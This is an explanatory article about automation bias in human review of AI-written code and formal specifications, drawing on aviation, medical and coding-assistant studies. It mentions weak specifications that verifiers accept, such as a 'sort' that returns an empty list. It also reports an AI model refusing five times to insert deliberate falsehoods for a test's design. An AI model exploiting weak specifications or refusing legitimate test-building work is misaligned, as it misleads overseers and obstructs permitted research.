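# Automation bias when people review AI-authored code and formal specifications

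## What is automation bias, and what does it mean for someone reviewing code or a specification?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists have studied it mostly in people who work with automatic aids, such as pilots and clinicians. It has become a concern for programmers because AI systems now write a great deal of code, and programmers are often left to review it and decide whether to accept it. People have also begun to review AI-written formal specifications and formal statements of mathematical theorems. A formal specification states in a logical language what a program or system must do, precisely enough that a machine can check the program or system against it. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name and mentions no other psychological bias.

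Experiments can test whether reviewers check work less carefully because an AI wrote it, and most of the experiments so far concern code. Mistakes in a specification are harder to catch by machine than mistakes in code, so the reviewer's care matters more for specifications.

### Omission, commission and complacency

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on simulated flight tasks and similar scenarios, divides the mistakes that automation bias produces into two kinds. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when a person follows an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it.

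Both kinds of error have counterparts in code review. A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a password typed into a file because an automatic scanner gave no warnings about the change. A reviewer makes a commission error by agreeing with an AI tool that a length check is redundant and can be deleted, although a line further up shows that the input can be empty. Approving a wrong AI-written function is also a commission error, since the function is itself what the system recommends. Accepting a wrong artifact or suggestion is also called over-compliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-compliance.

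Complacency is a related problem, more of attention than of decision, in which a person monitors the automation too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that sought one model for both phenomena, notes that researchers had usually treated them separately. It places complacency in situations where a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A reviewer with a dozen changes waiting who skims the one from a usually reliable tool is complacent, and more time might help. More time might not help a reviewer who reads every line, sees something odd, and defers to the tool anyway, because that is automation bias without a lapse of attention.

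A missed fault is not enough to show automation bias, because people also miss faults in code that their colleagues wrote. Showing the bias requires a comparison. Skitka gave people the same events with and without an automated monitoring aid, so extra misses in the group with the aid could be attributed to it. This comparison was impossible for commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive from the aid, because the group without the aid had no directive to follow. Code review partly avoids this limit, because an experimenter can show two groups the same wrong function and tell one that an AI wrote it and the other that a colleague did.

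### Code, specifications and verifiers

In most software projects, programmers propose changes to the shared code by submitting pull requests, which others can read line by line before the changes are added. A reviewer approves each request, asks for corrections or rejects it. Automated tests help by running the program on chosen inputs and checking for the expected results, but nobody can test every input.

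Formal verification covers every permitted input at once, but it needs more parts. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines them for programs written by a language model. The specification describes the intended behaviour in a formal language: the types of the inputs and outputs, and the conditions each must meet. The code is the program that runs. The proof demonstrates that the code satisfies the specification, and a verifier is the software that checks the proof. Dafny, Verus and Lean are three systems for this work.

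Once the verifier has accepted a proof, a person has little reason to check the code for violations of the specification. The reviewer's job is then to check the specification, and there is no second specification that would reveal a mistake in it.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Take a program that should put a list of numbers in increasing order, turning [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. Someone writes this specification for it:

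for every position i in the result except the last, result[i] ≤ result[i+1].

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has no neighbouring pair in the wrong order. The verifier correctly passes this program, and also one that always returns [7]. *Loop invariants* (2012), which collects standard algorithms with their specifications, includes the missing half of this specification, which requires the result to be a permutation of the input, with the same elements each occurring the same number of times.

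*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines two terms that describe the fault precisely. A formal specification is sound if every behaviour it admits is one the user intends, and complete if it admits every behaviour the user intends. The order-only specification is complete because it admits the properly sorted list, but unsound because it also admits the empty one. Software can compare two formulas, but it cannot check a formula against the user's intention, because only the user knows what that is. So a person has to read the specification, compare it with what the program is for, and object if the two do not match.

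One specification in the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues was supposed to describe a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and it required a number to be in the result exactly when the number is in the input *and* occurs once in the result. A language model's solution returned the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. The flaw is the placement of "occurs once in the result". If a number is in the input but missing from the result, "it is in the result" and "it is in the input and occurs once in the result" are both false, so the condition holds. Any ordered selection of the input's numbers without repeats would have passed. Membership, uniqueness and order all appear in the specification, so a skimming reader could easily approve it. The file contained an example with the expected answer, but only as a comment, which Lean does not run.

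Bursuc and colleagues also inspected by hand five randomly chosen solutions that the verifier had accepted for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so a sample of successes probably overstates their share of the whole benchmark.

Mathematicians who write theorems in formal languages have the same problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, calls a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one a misformalization. It sorts misformalizations by cause: the formalizer mistranslated a clear source, the source left out a detail that a formal statement has to spell out, or the source was itself wrong. Contributors have fixed 291 of them, and more than four in five were mistranslations, which a reader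 has some chance of catching by comparing the statement with its source.

A flawed formal statement can differ only slightly from the intended one. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, lists missing parentheses that change how a specification parses, and an "and" where "if … then" was meant. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) cites a subtler case from the mathematics of packing equal balls. Hales's bound on the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is π/√18 + c/r, with a constant c that may depend on the packing. Scharf observed in 2017 that the intended statement needs a single c that works for all packings. A proof checker would accept a valid proof of either version.

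The Formal Conjectures project requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution. Most recent contributors use AI tools to write their statements, so reviewers now spend much of their effort on AI-assisted work.

### Measuring a drop in vigilance

Vigilance here means how thoroughly a reviewer looks for errors. Researchers measure it by the errors the reviewer finds, the time they spend, where they look, or the checks they run. Experimenters often plant a known number of errors, called seeded errors, so they can calculate what share the reviewer found. Planting them can be difficult. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a test of AI skills whose designers asked the AI model to slip a falsehood into its draft. The model refused in all five attempts, so they now let it reply honestly and have a separate program insert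 the errors afterwards.

Counting the faults caught is not enough, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes to one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. For a reviewer, let H be the hit rate, the share of faulty artifacts that the reviewer flags, and F the false-alarm rate, the share of sound artifacts that the reviewer rejects. Then

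d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the standard normal curve: z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty artifacts from sound ones. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before rejecting, and a higher c means a more lenient reviewer.

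Here are two invented reviewers, each of whom judges 1,000 artifacts, 100 of them faulty.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate H | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate F | 20% | 8% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 0.58 |
| Faults missed | 20 | 40 |
| Sound artifacts rejected | 180 | 72 |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 88.8% |

Reviewer B misses twice as many faults as A with almost the same ability to discriminate. The difference is leniency. Plain accuracy would hide this completely, and would even rank B above A, because sound artifacts are so much more common than faulty ones. (Someone who approved all 1,000 unread would score 90%.)

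If reviewers of AI-written work started to resemble B, they would still see faults about as well but would need more evidence before objecting. Skimming should instead lower d′, because faulty and sound work look more alike to someone who reads less of it. Presumably, clearer instructions about when to reject would help reviewers like B, while time, training or better tools would help those who skim.

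Leniency is sometimes appropriate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best threshold: the odds that an artifact is sound, multiplied by the stakes of judging sound work correctly and divided by the stakes of judging faulty work correctly. If one artifact in ten is faulty, the odds are 9 to 1. If faulty work also matters nine times as much as sound work, the two factors cancel and A's neutral criterion is ideal. B's criterion would suit a project where faulty work matters only about three and a half times as much. On this account, over-reliance means using a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means using one too strict. A test that scores only the faults people catch rewards suspicion, so a good test also includes correct artifacts that look surprising.

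In a study with four seeded errors, some reviewers will catch all four, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty items, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. False alarms get the same adjustment. Even then, estimates from so few items are rough.

A person's criterion can shift without a measurable change in accuracy, as Benk and Miller (2026) found in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some alone and others with various forms of AI output that was about 70% accurate. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 than for people without AI. A hit in this experiment meant spotting a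 theme, so the direction of the shift does not carry over to finding faults in code. The results also give reason for caution about using time as a measure, since people with only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per judgment and people who explored the evidence without one took 48.5, with much the same accuracy.

### Three questions that people run together

The question "Does AI make reviewers careless?" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own experiment. All of these experiments can use the order-only sorting specification.

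One meaning of automation bias is the effect of an assistant on a person's own work. To measure it, an experimenter has half the participants write the sorting specification alone and half write it with an AI assistant, then counts how many in each group leave out the permutation requirement. A much-discussed finding that programmers with an assistant wrote less secure code came from this kind of comparison. This count depends on both how often the assistant leaves the requirement out and how often the person notices, so a group with an excellent assistant could do well without checking anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* proposes separating the two by marking the finished work regardless of who drafted it, then switching the AI off and asking people what their own work does.

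A provenance label tells the reviewer, truthfully or not, who or what wrote the artifact. To test the label's effect, an experiment can give every reviewer the same faulty specification, with half told that an engineer wrote it and half that an AI did. Because the text is identical, any difference in d′ or c between the groups must come from what they believe about the author. The difference could be in either direction. Distrust of AI, for example, would lower c, so reviewers would catch more faults but also reject more sound work.

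An experimenter can also leave out the label and vary features of the AI-written text itself. For example, one group sees a bare formula, and another sees the same formula under a tidy comment stating that the function returns a sorted version of its input. If the comment accurately describes the intention but not the formula, someone who reads it instead of the formula will miss the fault. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran an experiment of this type with language models as the reviewers. They held each recommendation and its evidence fixed, and varied the labels on the evidence and the written account of how the recommendation was reached. Longer accounts left error detection near its ceiling but made the models reject more correct work. In the most susceptible model, the rejection rate for correct work rose from 58% to 96%. Presentation alone therefore shifted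 the models' criterion towards rejection, though people may react differently.

Records from working projects usually contain all three effects. A pull request from a coding agent may carry the agent's name, is written in the agent's style, and may come from a person who relied on the agent while preparing it. If reviewers let more faults through in such requests, removing the label would help only to the extent that the label was the cause.

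## When do people over-trust automated aids in aviation and medicine?

In aviation and medicine, people with an automated aid usually do better overall than people without one, but much worse when the aid fails. How much worse depends on the aid, the task and the person.

### Simulated flights

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a monitoring aid, using 80 students and a simple flight simulator. Each student flew eight flights of about eight minutes. A joystick task took up most of their attention, but they also had to watch gauges and a map, and press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and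 map were always right.

The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to flag six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the reading that contradicted each one was on the same screen.

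The aid still improved overall accuracy. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. By these averages, the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 on events it got wrong. If people had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving overall accuracy once it failed on about one event in five.

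The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated only 81%, so overestimating the aid does not explain these errors. Still, students who thought it failed more often made fewer errors, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more.

A follow-up with 144 students tested three precautions. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some heard in training that they must verify each instruction. None of these precautions reduced errors. Training that explained omission and commission errors lowered the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but it had no effect on missed events.

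Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias* (1998) tested airline pilots because students in a laboratory have little training and nothing at stake. The 25 pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. In one scenario, the warning system reported an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a real fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Acting on little evidence makes some sense because ignoring a real fire is worse than losing a healthy engine, but checking the other instruments would have taken very little effort. Afterwards, pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared, so people's own accounts of what they checked are weak evidence.

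### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, trace both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to whatever seems to be under control. Each time the aid is right, or its error has no visible consequence, the person learns to check a little less. Temperament, workload and the aid's record affect how much checking declines.

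If this is right, people should miss more failures when other tasks compete for their attention and when the aid has a long clean record. Experts should be susceptible too, because they also divide their attention. Telling people to be careful should do little. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had already tested the predictions about workload and record in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993). Volunteers monitored an automated system while doing two manual tasks. Those whose system had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between higher and lower reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures easily.

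In this account, paying attention means taking in information as well as looking at it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with medical students, notes that earlier research found a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open information showing that the aid is wrong but follow the aid anyway. A record of where someone looked can therefore overstate how much they checked. It is also hard to distinguish someone who skims from someone who reads everything and defers to the aid, since the second person may have taken in less than their reading suggests.

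### Reliability, workload and the effort of checking

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields, with an emphasis on healthcare. From the clinical experiments that could be pooled, they estimated that wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. They also found that workload, task complexity, time pressure, experience and trust affected the size of the bias.

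A more accurate aid makes fewer mistakes, but people are less prepared for the ones that remain. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* gives this as a reason why better software alone will not solve the problem. The overall error rate may fall, but clinicians who leave error detection to the software become less able to notice when it fails.

The same experiment is evidence against a simple link with workload. In it, 120 medical students prescribed for simulated patients using software that was supposed to flag unsafe prescriptions. When the software failed to flag a hazard, omission errors rose by 24.5% to 33.3% compared with having no alerts. When it raised a false alert, students went along with it 52% to 66% of the time. Interrupting some of the prescribing tasks and making others more complicated did not affect the bias. Checking did seem to matter, since prescribers consult drug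 references less when alerts are available, and those who spend less time on the references make more errors.

Lyell and Coiera proposed a different explanation in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017). They found 40 studies in which people could have done the task by hand and verified the aid's output, and they rated how complex that verification was. Checking a warning about a gauge takes one glance, while checking a proposed diagnosis means finding several pieces of information, remembering them and working out whether they fit together. Contrary to the usual view in aviation research, they found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically where the task was diagnosis and verification was complex. They suggest that the total mental load matters, whether it comes from doing several tasks at once or from one difficult check.

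This would reconcile the monitoring experiments with the medical ones, but the evidence is indirect. Only six of the 40 studies came from healthcare, few of them tested the bias statistically against a control group, and Lyell and Coiera compared tasks across studies that differed in many other ways. The prescribing experiment varied complexity directly and found no effect, although the range of complexity it tested may have been too narrow to show one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, does report the same pattern, with users deferring more as an output becomes harder to corroborate.

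### Experience and accountability

Experience helps, but less than one might hope. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

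| Radiologists' experience | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the advice was good, so a department that looked only at ordinary performance would not have known which of its readers were vulnerable. The drop is far larger than the 26% Goddard and colleagues estimated, but Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice, while Goddard and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice. A real product that was wrong on 30% of images would probably also soon lose its users' confidence.

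In a chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, *Do as AI say* (2021), some physicians saw advice labelled as coming from an AI and others saw it labelled as coming from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists thought less of the advice when it was labelled as the AI's. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy under either label, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. The less experienced physicians trusted the AI more than the radiologists did, according to The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?*. In the same article, the researchers' explanation is that physicians fail to filter out bad advice because, once they receive a diagnosis, they start testing it and stop searching for evidence from scratch.

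People with less experience also have more to gain from an aid. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of rare blood disorders, suggestions from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Experience with the task is also different from experience with the tool. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites conflicting evidence from Goddard and colleagues' review. Confidence in one's own judgment reduces reliance, but long familiarity with a device can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts.

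The results on accountability are also mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some of their pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to say they feel accountable. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did make fewer errors of both kinds. The instruction may have had little effect on the pilots because they already answer for their decisions at work.

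### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

Unlike a gauge warning of a few words, a language model can give a full argument for its diagnosis, and a doctor can ask it for more. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of such advice in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

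Physicians who received only sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning rubric, while those who received altered, unsound recommendations for three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

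The trial had no group that worked without AI, so its result doesn't show how much of the difference came from bad advice misleading one group and how much from good advice helping the other. Other experiments suggest that bad advice caused at least part of the difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice lowered accuracy below its baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not remove the effect.

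In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked at what makes doctors give up a correct answer. Each of 46 physicians first answered 16 dermatology questions alone. For each question, they then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

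In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 65% of these, which Chanda and colleagues take as a sign that they relied on the model selectively rather than always deferring to it. But the rate varied widely with the model's citations. Physicians resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support it, compared with 8 of 23 when at least one did. These are small numbers, and nobody assigned supportive citations at random. Subtle mistakes are probably both harder to spot and easier to find a plausible source for, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference. The physicians had also committed to an answer before seeing the model's, which may have protected them.

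### When faults are rare

A better aid also changes how often there is anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, in a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed a larger share of the tools when fewer images contained one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The last column below applies the measured miss rates to 1,000 images:

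| Images that contain a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

A more reliable source of work could have the same effect on the people who check it. They would miss a larger share of the errors, even though fewer errors got past them in total. A test full of errors would then overstate how well they do in normal use. A manager who assumed that the test's 7% miss rate also applied at the lowest prevalence would expect 0.7 missed tools per 1,000 images, but the true figure is more than four times as high.

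Later experiments by Wolfe's group indicate that most of the effect is a change in the response criterion. People who rarely see a target need more evidence before they report one, and they also stop searching sooner. Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many of the misses were hasty key presses, and the effect shrank greatly when they let people correct themselves. But the effect also appears in experts at work, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known outcomes into the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there and 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer.

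There are fewer studies outside visual search, and they disagree. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found in *Hacking the Human* that people working through emails caught a smaller share of malicious messages when they were rare. Levari and colleagues found the opposite in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They asked people to pick out blue dots among purple ones, threatening faces among neutral ones, and unethical research proposals. As blue dots grew rare, people started to call purple dots blue, and as unethical proposals grew rare, people rejected proposals they would have let through before. In signal detection terms, these people lowered their criterion c, the amount of evidence they needed to report a target, while Wolfe's searchers raised theirs.

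Feedback explains some of the disagreement. Lyu and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that when targets were rare, people missed more of them if they learned after each judgment whether it was correct, and counted more things as targets if they did not. But the radiologists got no immediate feedback and still missed more cancers when cancers were rare. It is therefore uncertain whether people who review written work and seldom hear about their mistakes would miss more errors or flag more text as wrong when errors are rare.

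### When people reject good advice

Many experiments find that people trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that title. Their participants had to decide whether a statistical model or a person would make the forecasts that determined their pay. Participants forgave a person's errors more readily than the model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human.

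According to an August 2026 article in Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies find algorithm aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Some trials of doctors with language models fit this. In a 2024 trial summarized in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Some physicians with access presumably ignored good advice, although they may also have prompted the model less skilfully than the researchers did.

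Logg, Minson and Moore reported the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People making estimates moved further towards numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

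Much of the conflict comes from what people know when they decide. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors before deciding whether to rely on it at all. Skitka's students and Dratsch's radiologists already had the aid and had to discover each error for themselves. People have to see an aid's errors to become averse to it, and automation bias makes them less likely to notice those errors. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that control also matters, because people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

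The same people can trust an aid too much in some cases and too little in others. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians switched from a correct answer to the model's wrong one in 35% of the cases where that was possible, and failed to adopt the model's correct answer in 36% of the cases where their own was wrong. Trusting the model less would have reduced the first figure but raised the second.

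### The conditions in brief

People are more likely to follow a wrong aid, or to miss what it misses, when:

- the aid has been consistently right so far;
- other tasks compete for their attention, at least when the work is monitoring;
- checking the output takes a lot of searching and reasoning;
- they have little experience of the task, although experts are also susceptible;
- they feel that the aid has taken over responsibility;
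- wrong advice comes with something that appears to support it;
- faults are rare, an effect that is well established only for visual search.

People are more likely to reject a good aid when they have seen it make mistakes, when they are experts, and when they must choose between its judgment and their own without being able to adjust the aid's.

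## Do people who program with an AI assistant write less secure code and feel more confident?

In one well-known experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more confident that it was secure. However, the assistant used a 2022 model, the statistical evidence is weaker than this summary suggests, and later experiments have not found the two effects together. We can also learn only a little about review from these experiments, because participants were writing their own programs and checking the assistant's code was only part of that work.

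### Five security tasks with Codex

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, analysed how 47 people handled five short programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 worked without it. Two thirds were undergraduates, and 15% wrote code professionally. Everyone could search the web and knew that the tasks concerned security. People with the assistant typed requests into a separate window and copied over what they wanted to keep.

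Two raters judged the answers. They rated these shares as fully secure:

| Task | With assistant | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

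One familiar mistake was to build a database command by pasting the user's input into it. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a command where a name should go and the database runs it. Passing the input separately prevents this, because the database then treats it purely as data. Codex often suggested code that pasted the input in. Perry and colleagues report this flaw in 36% of the answers from people with the assistant and 7% of the answers from people without it.

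The directory task called for a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a directory called /safedir. One participant first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file and got one that worked. They then added the restriction to their request, and the assistant produced a function that rejects any path that doesn't start with "/safedir". The participant accepted this function, but it is insecure. The path /safedir/../private/keys starts with "/safedir" but leads outside the directory, because ".." means "go up one level". A secure function works out where a path leads before comparing it with the permitted directory.

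Another participant did test the assistant's code for the signing task. The assistant had left out a line that loads a library. The participant worked this out from the error messages, added the line, wrote some tests and submitted the code once it passed. The tests showed that the code signed messages but could not show that it did so securely.

After the tasks, participants rated how secure they thought their answers were. People with the assistant gave higher average ratings on every task. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant gave an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.0 for those without it.

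Among participants who had the assistant, those who wrote secure code trusted it less. On the directory task, people who wrote secure code rated their trust in the assistant to produce secure code at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for people who wrote insecure code. On the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.53. Trust may have led people to check less. But people who know more about security may also trust the assistant less and write better code anyway. Copying behavior on the encryption task gives some support to this second explanation, since participants without security experience copied 22.4% of the assistant's outputs into their code, while those with experience copied 9.2%.

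### How strong is the result?

On the signing task, one of the 33 people with the assistant (3%) wrote a secure answer, compared with three of the 14 without it (21%). The unassisted group is so small that each person counts for seven percentage points. Perry and colleagues give p = 0.039 for the difference, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the assistant made no difference. But their chi-squared test is unreliable with so few secure answers, and Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.07. The raters classed no signing answers from either group as "insecure", and roughly 60% of the answers in each group as partially secure. The groups differed mainly in answers that did not run, were blank or could not be classified, which made up 36% of answers from people with the assistant and 14% of those from people without it.

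The SQL injection figures are inconsistent. In the text, 7% of the unassisted group (one person) wrote code open to SQL injection, but the results table classes 21% of the unassisted answers (three people) as insecure, which for this task means the same thing. Perhaps one figure is a slip, or the text counts injection more narrowly than the table does. The reported p = 0.041 depends on the lower figure. With three people instead of one, p would be about 0.3.

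Perry and colleagues also fitted regressions that controlled for student status, years of programming experience and whether people had taken a security class. Across all five tasks, the coefficient for having the assistant was −0.63 (p = 0.056), which means the estimated odds of a secure answer were about 47% lower with the assistant (95% confidence interval from 72% lower to 2% higher). The encryption task showed the clearest effect, but its p-value of 0.018 was above the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Perry and colleagues used because testing several tasks raises the chance of a false positive. None of the other four tasks came close to that threshold.

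The results for the C task show no clear harm from using the assistant. People with the assistant wrote somewhat more secure answers but were also more likely to introduce integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. Codex often produced JavaScript or Go when people wanted C, and nobody copied its output directly for this task.

The confidence ratings are averages reported without significance tests, and some come from very few people. According to the table of results, the average of 2.0 for unassisted people who wrote insecure encryption code comes from only two people. The contrast in trust on the signing task depends on the rating of the only person with the assistant who signed securely.

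It is still more likely than not that this assistant made code less secure on tasks like these, since four of the five comparisons point in that direction and the pooled estimate is close to statistical significance. The size of the effect is very uncertain. The experiment also tested only Codex, and a better model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

### A shopping list in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had already run a similar experiment and found that using an assistant did little or no harm to security. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Programmers manage memory by hand in C, and a mistake can let an attacker overwrite data or crash the program. Half the students had an assistant that suggested code as they typed. It ran on a less powerful version of Codex than the one in Perry's experiment.

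Three of the researchers then read every submission without knowing which group it came from. They counted severe bugs, meaning those on a published list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and divided by the number of lines of code.

The study used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data can rule out an increase larger than a chosen margin, in this case 10%. An ordinary significance test would not have suited the question, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The data ruled out an increase of more than 10% in severe bugs per line for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). Students with the assistant averaged up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line.

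The choice of measure affects this result. Students with the assistant wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines compared with 248, and more of their functions compiled. The same bugs look different when counted in other ways:

| Functions that compiled | With assistant | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions | 204 | 139 |
| Severe bugs | 451 | 290 |
| Severe bugs per function | 2.21 | 2.09 |

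The students with the assistant did slightly worse per function. The total number of severe bugs in their code was over 50% higher, mostly because they got more of the program working. The rate per function is probably the better measure of whether the assistant lowers code quality, but the total may matter more to someone who has to maintain the program.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced each bug in the assisted students' code to its source. About 63% came from the students and 36% from suggestions they had accepted, with or without changes. The students had written 60% of the code, so their lines and the assistant's were about equally buggy. One common bug stored a reference to an item's name instead of a copy, so the name could later vanish from memory. This bug usually appeared first in a suggestion, and the students who accepted it most often ended up with the most copies of it. One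 student saw it in 69 suggestions and accepted five.

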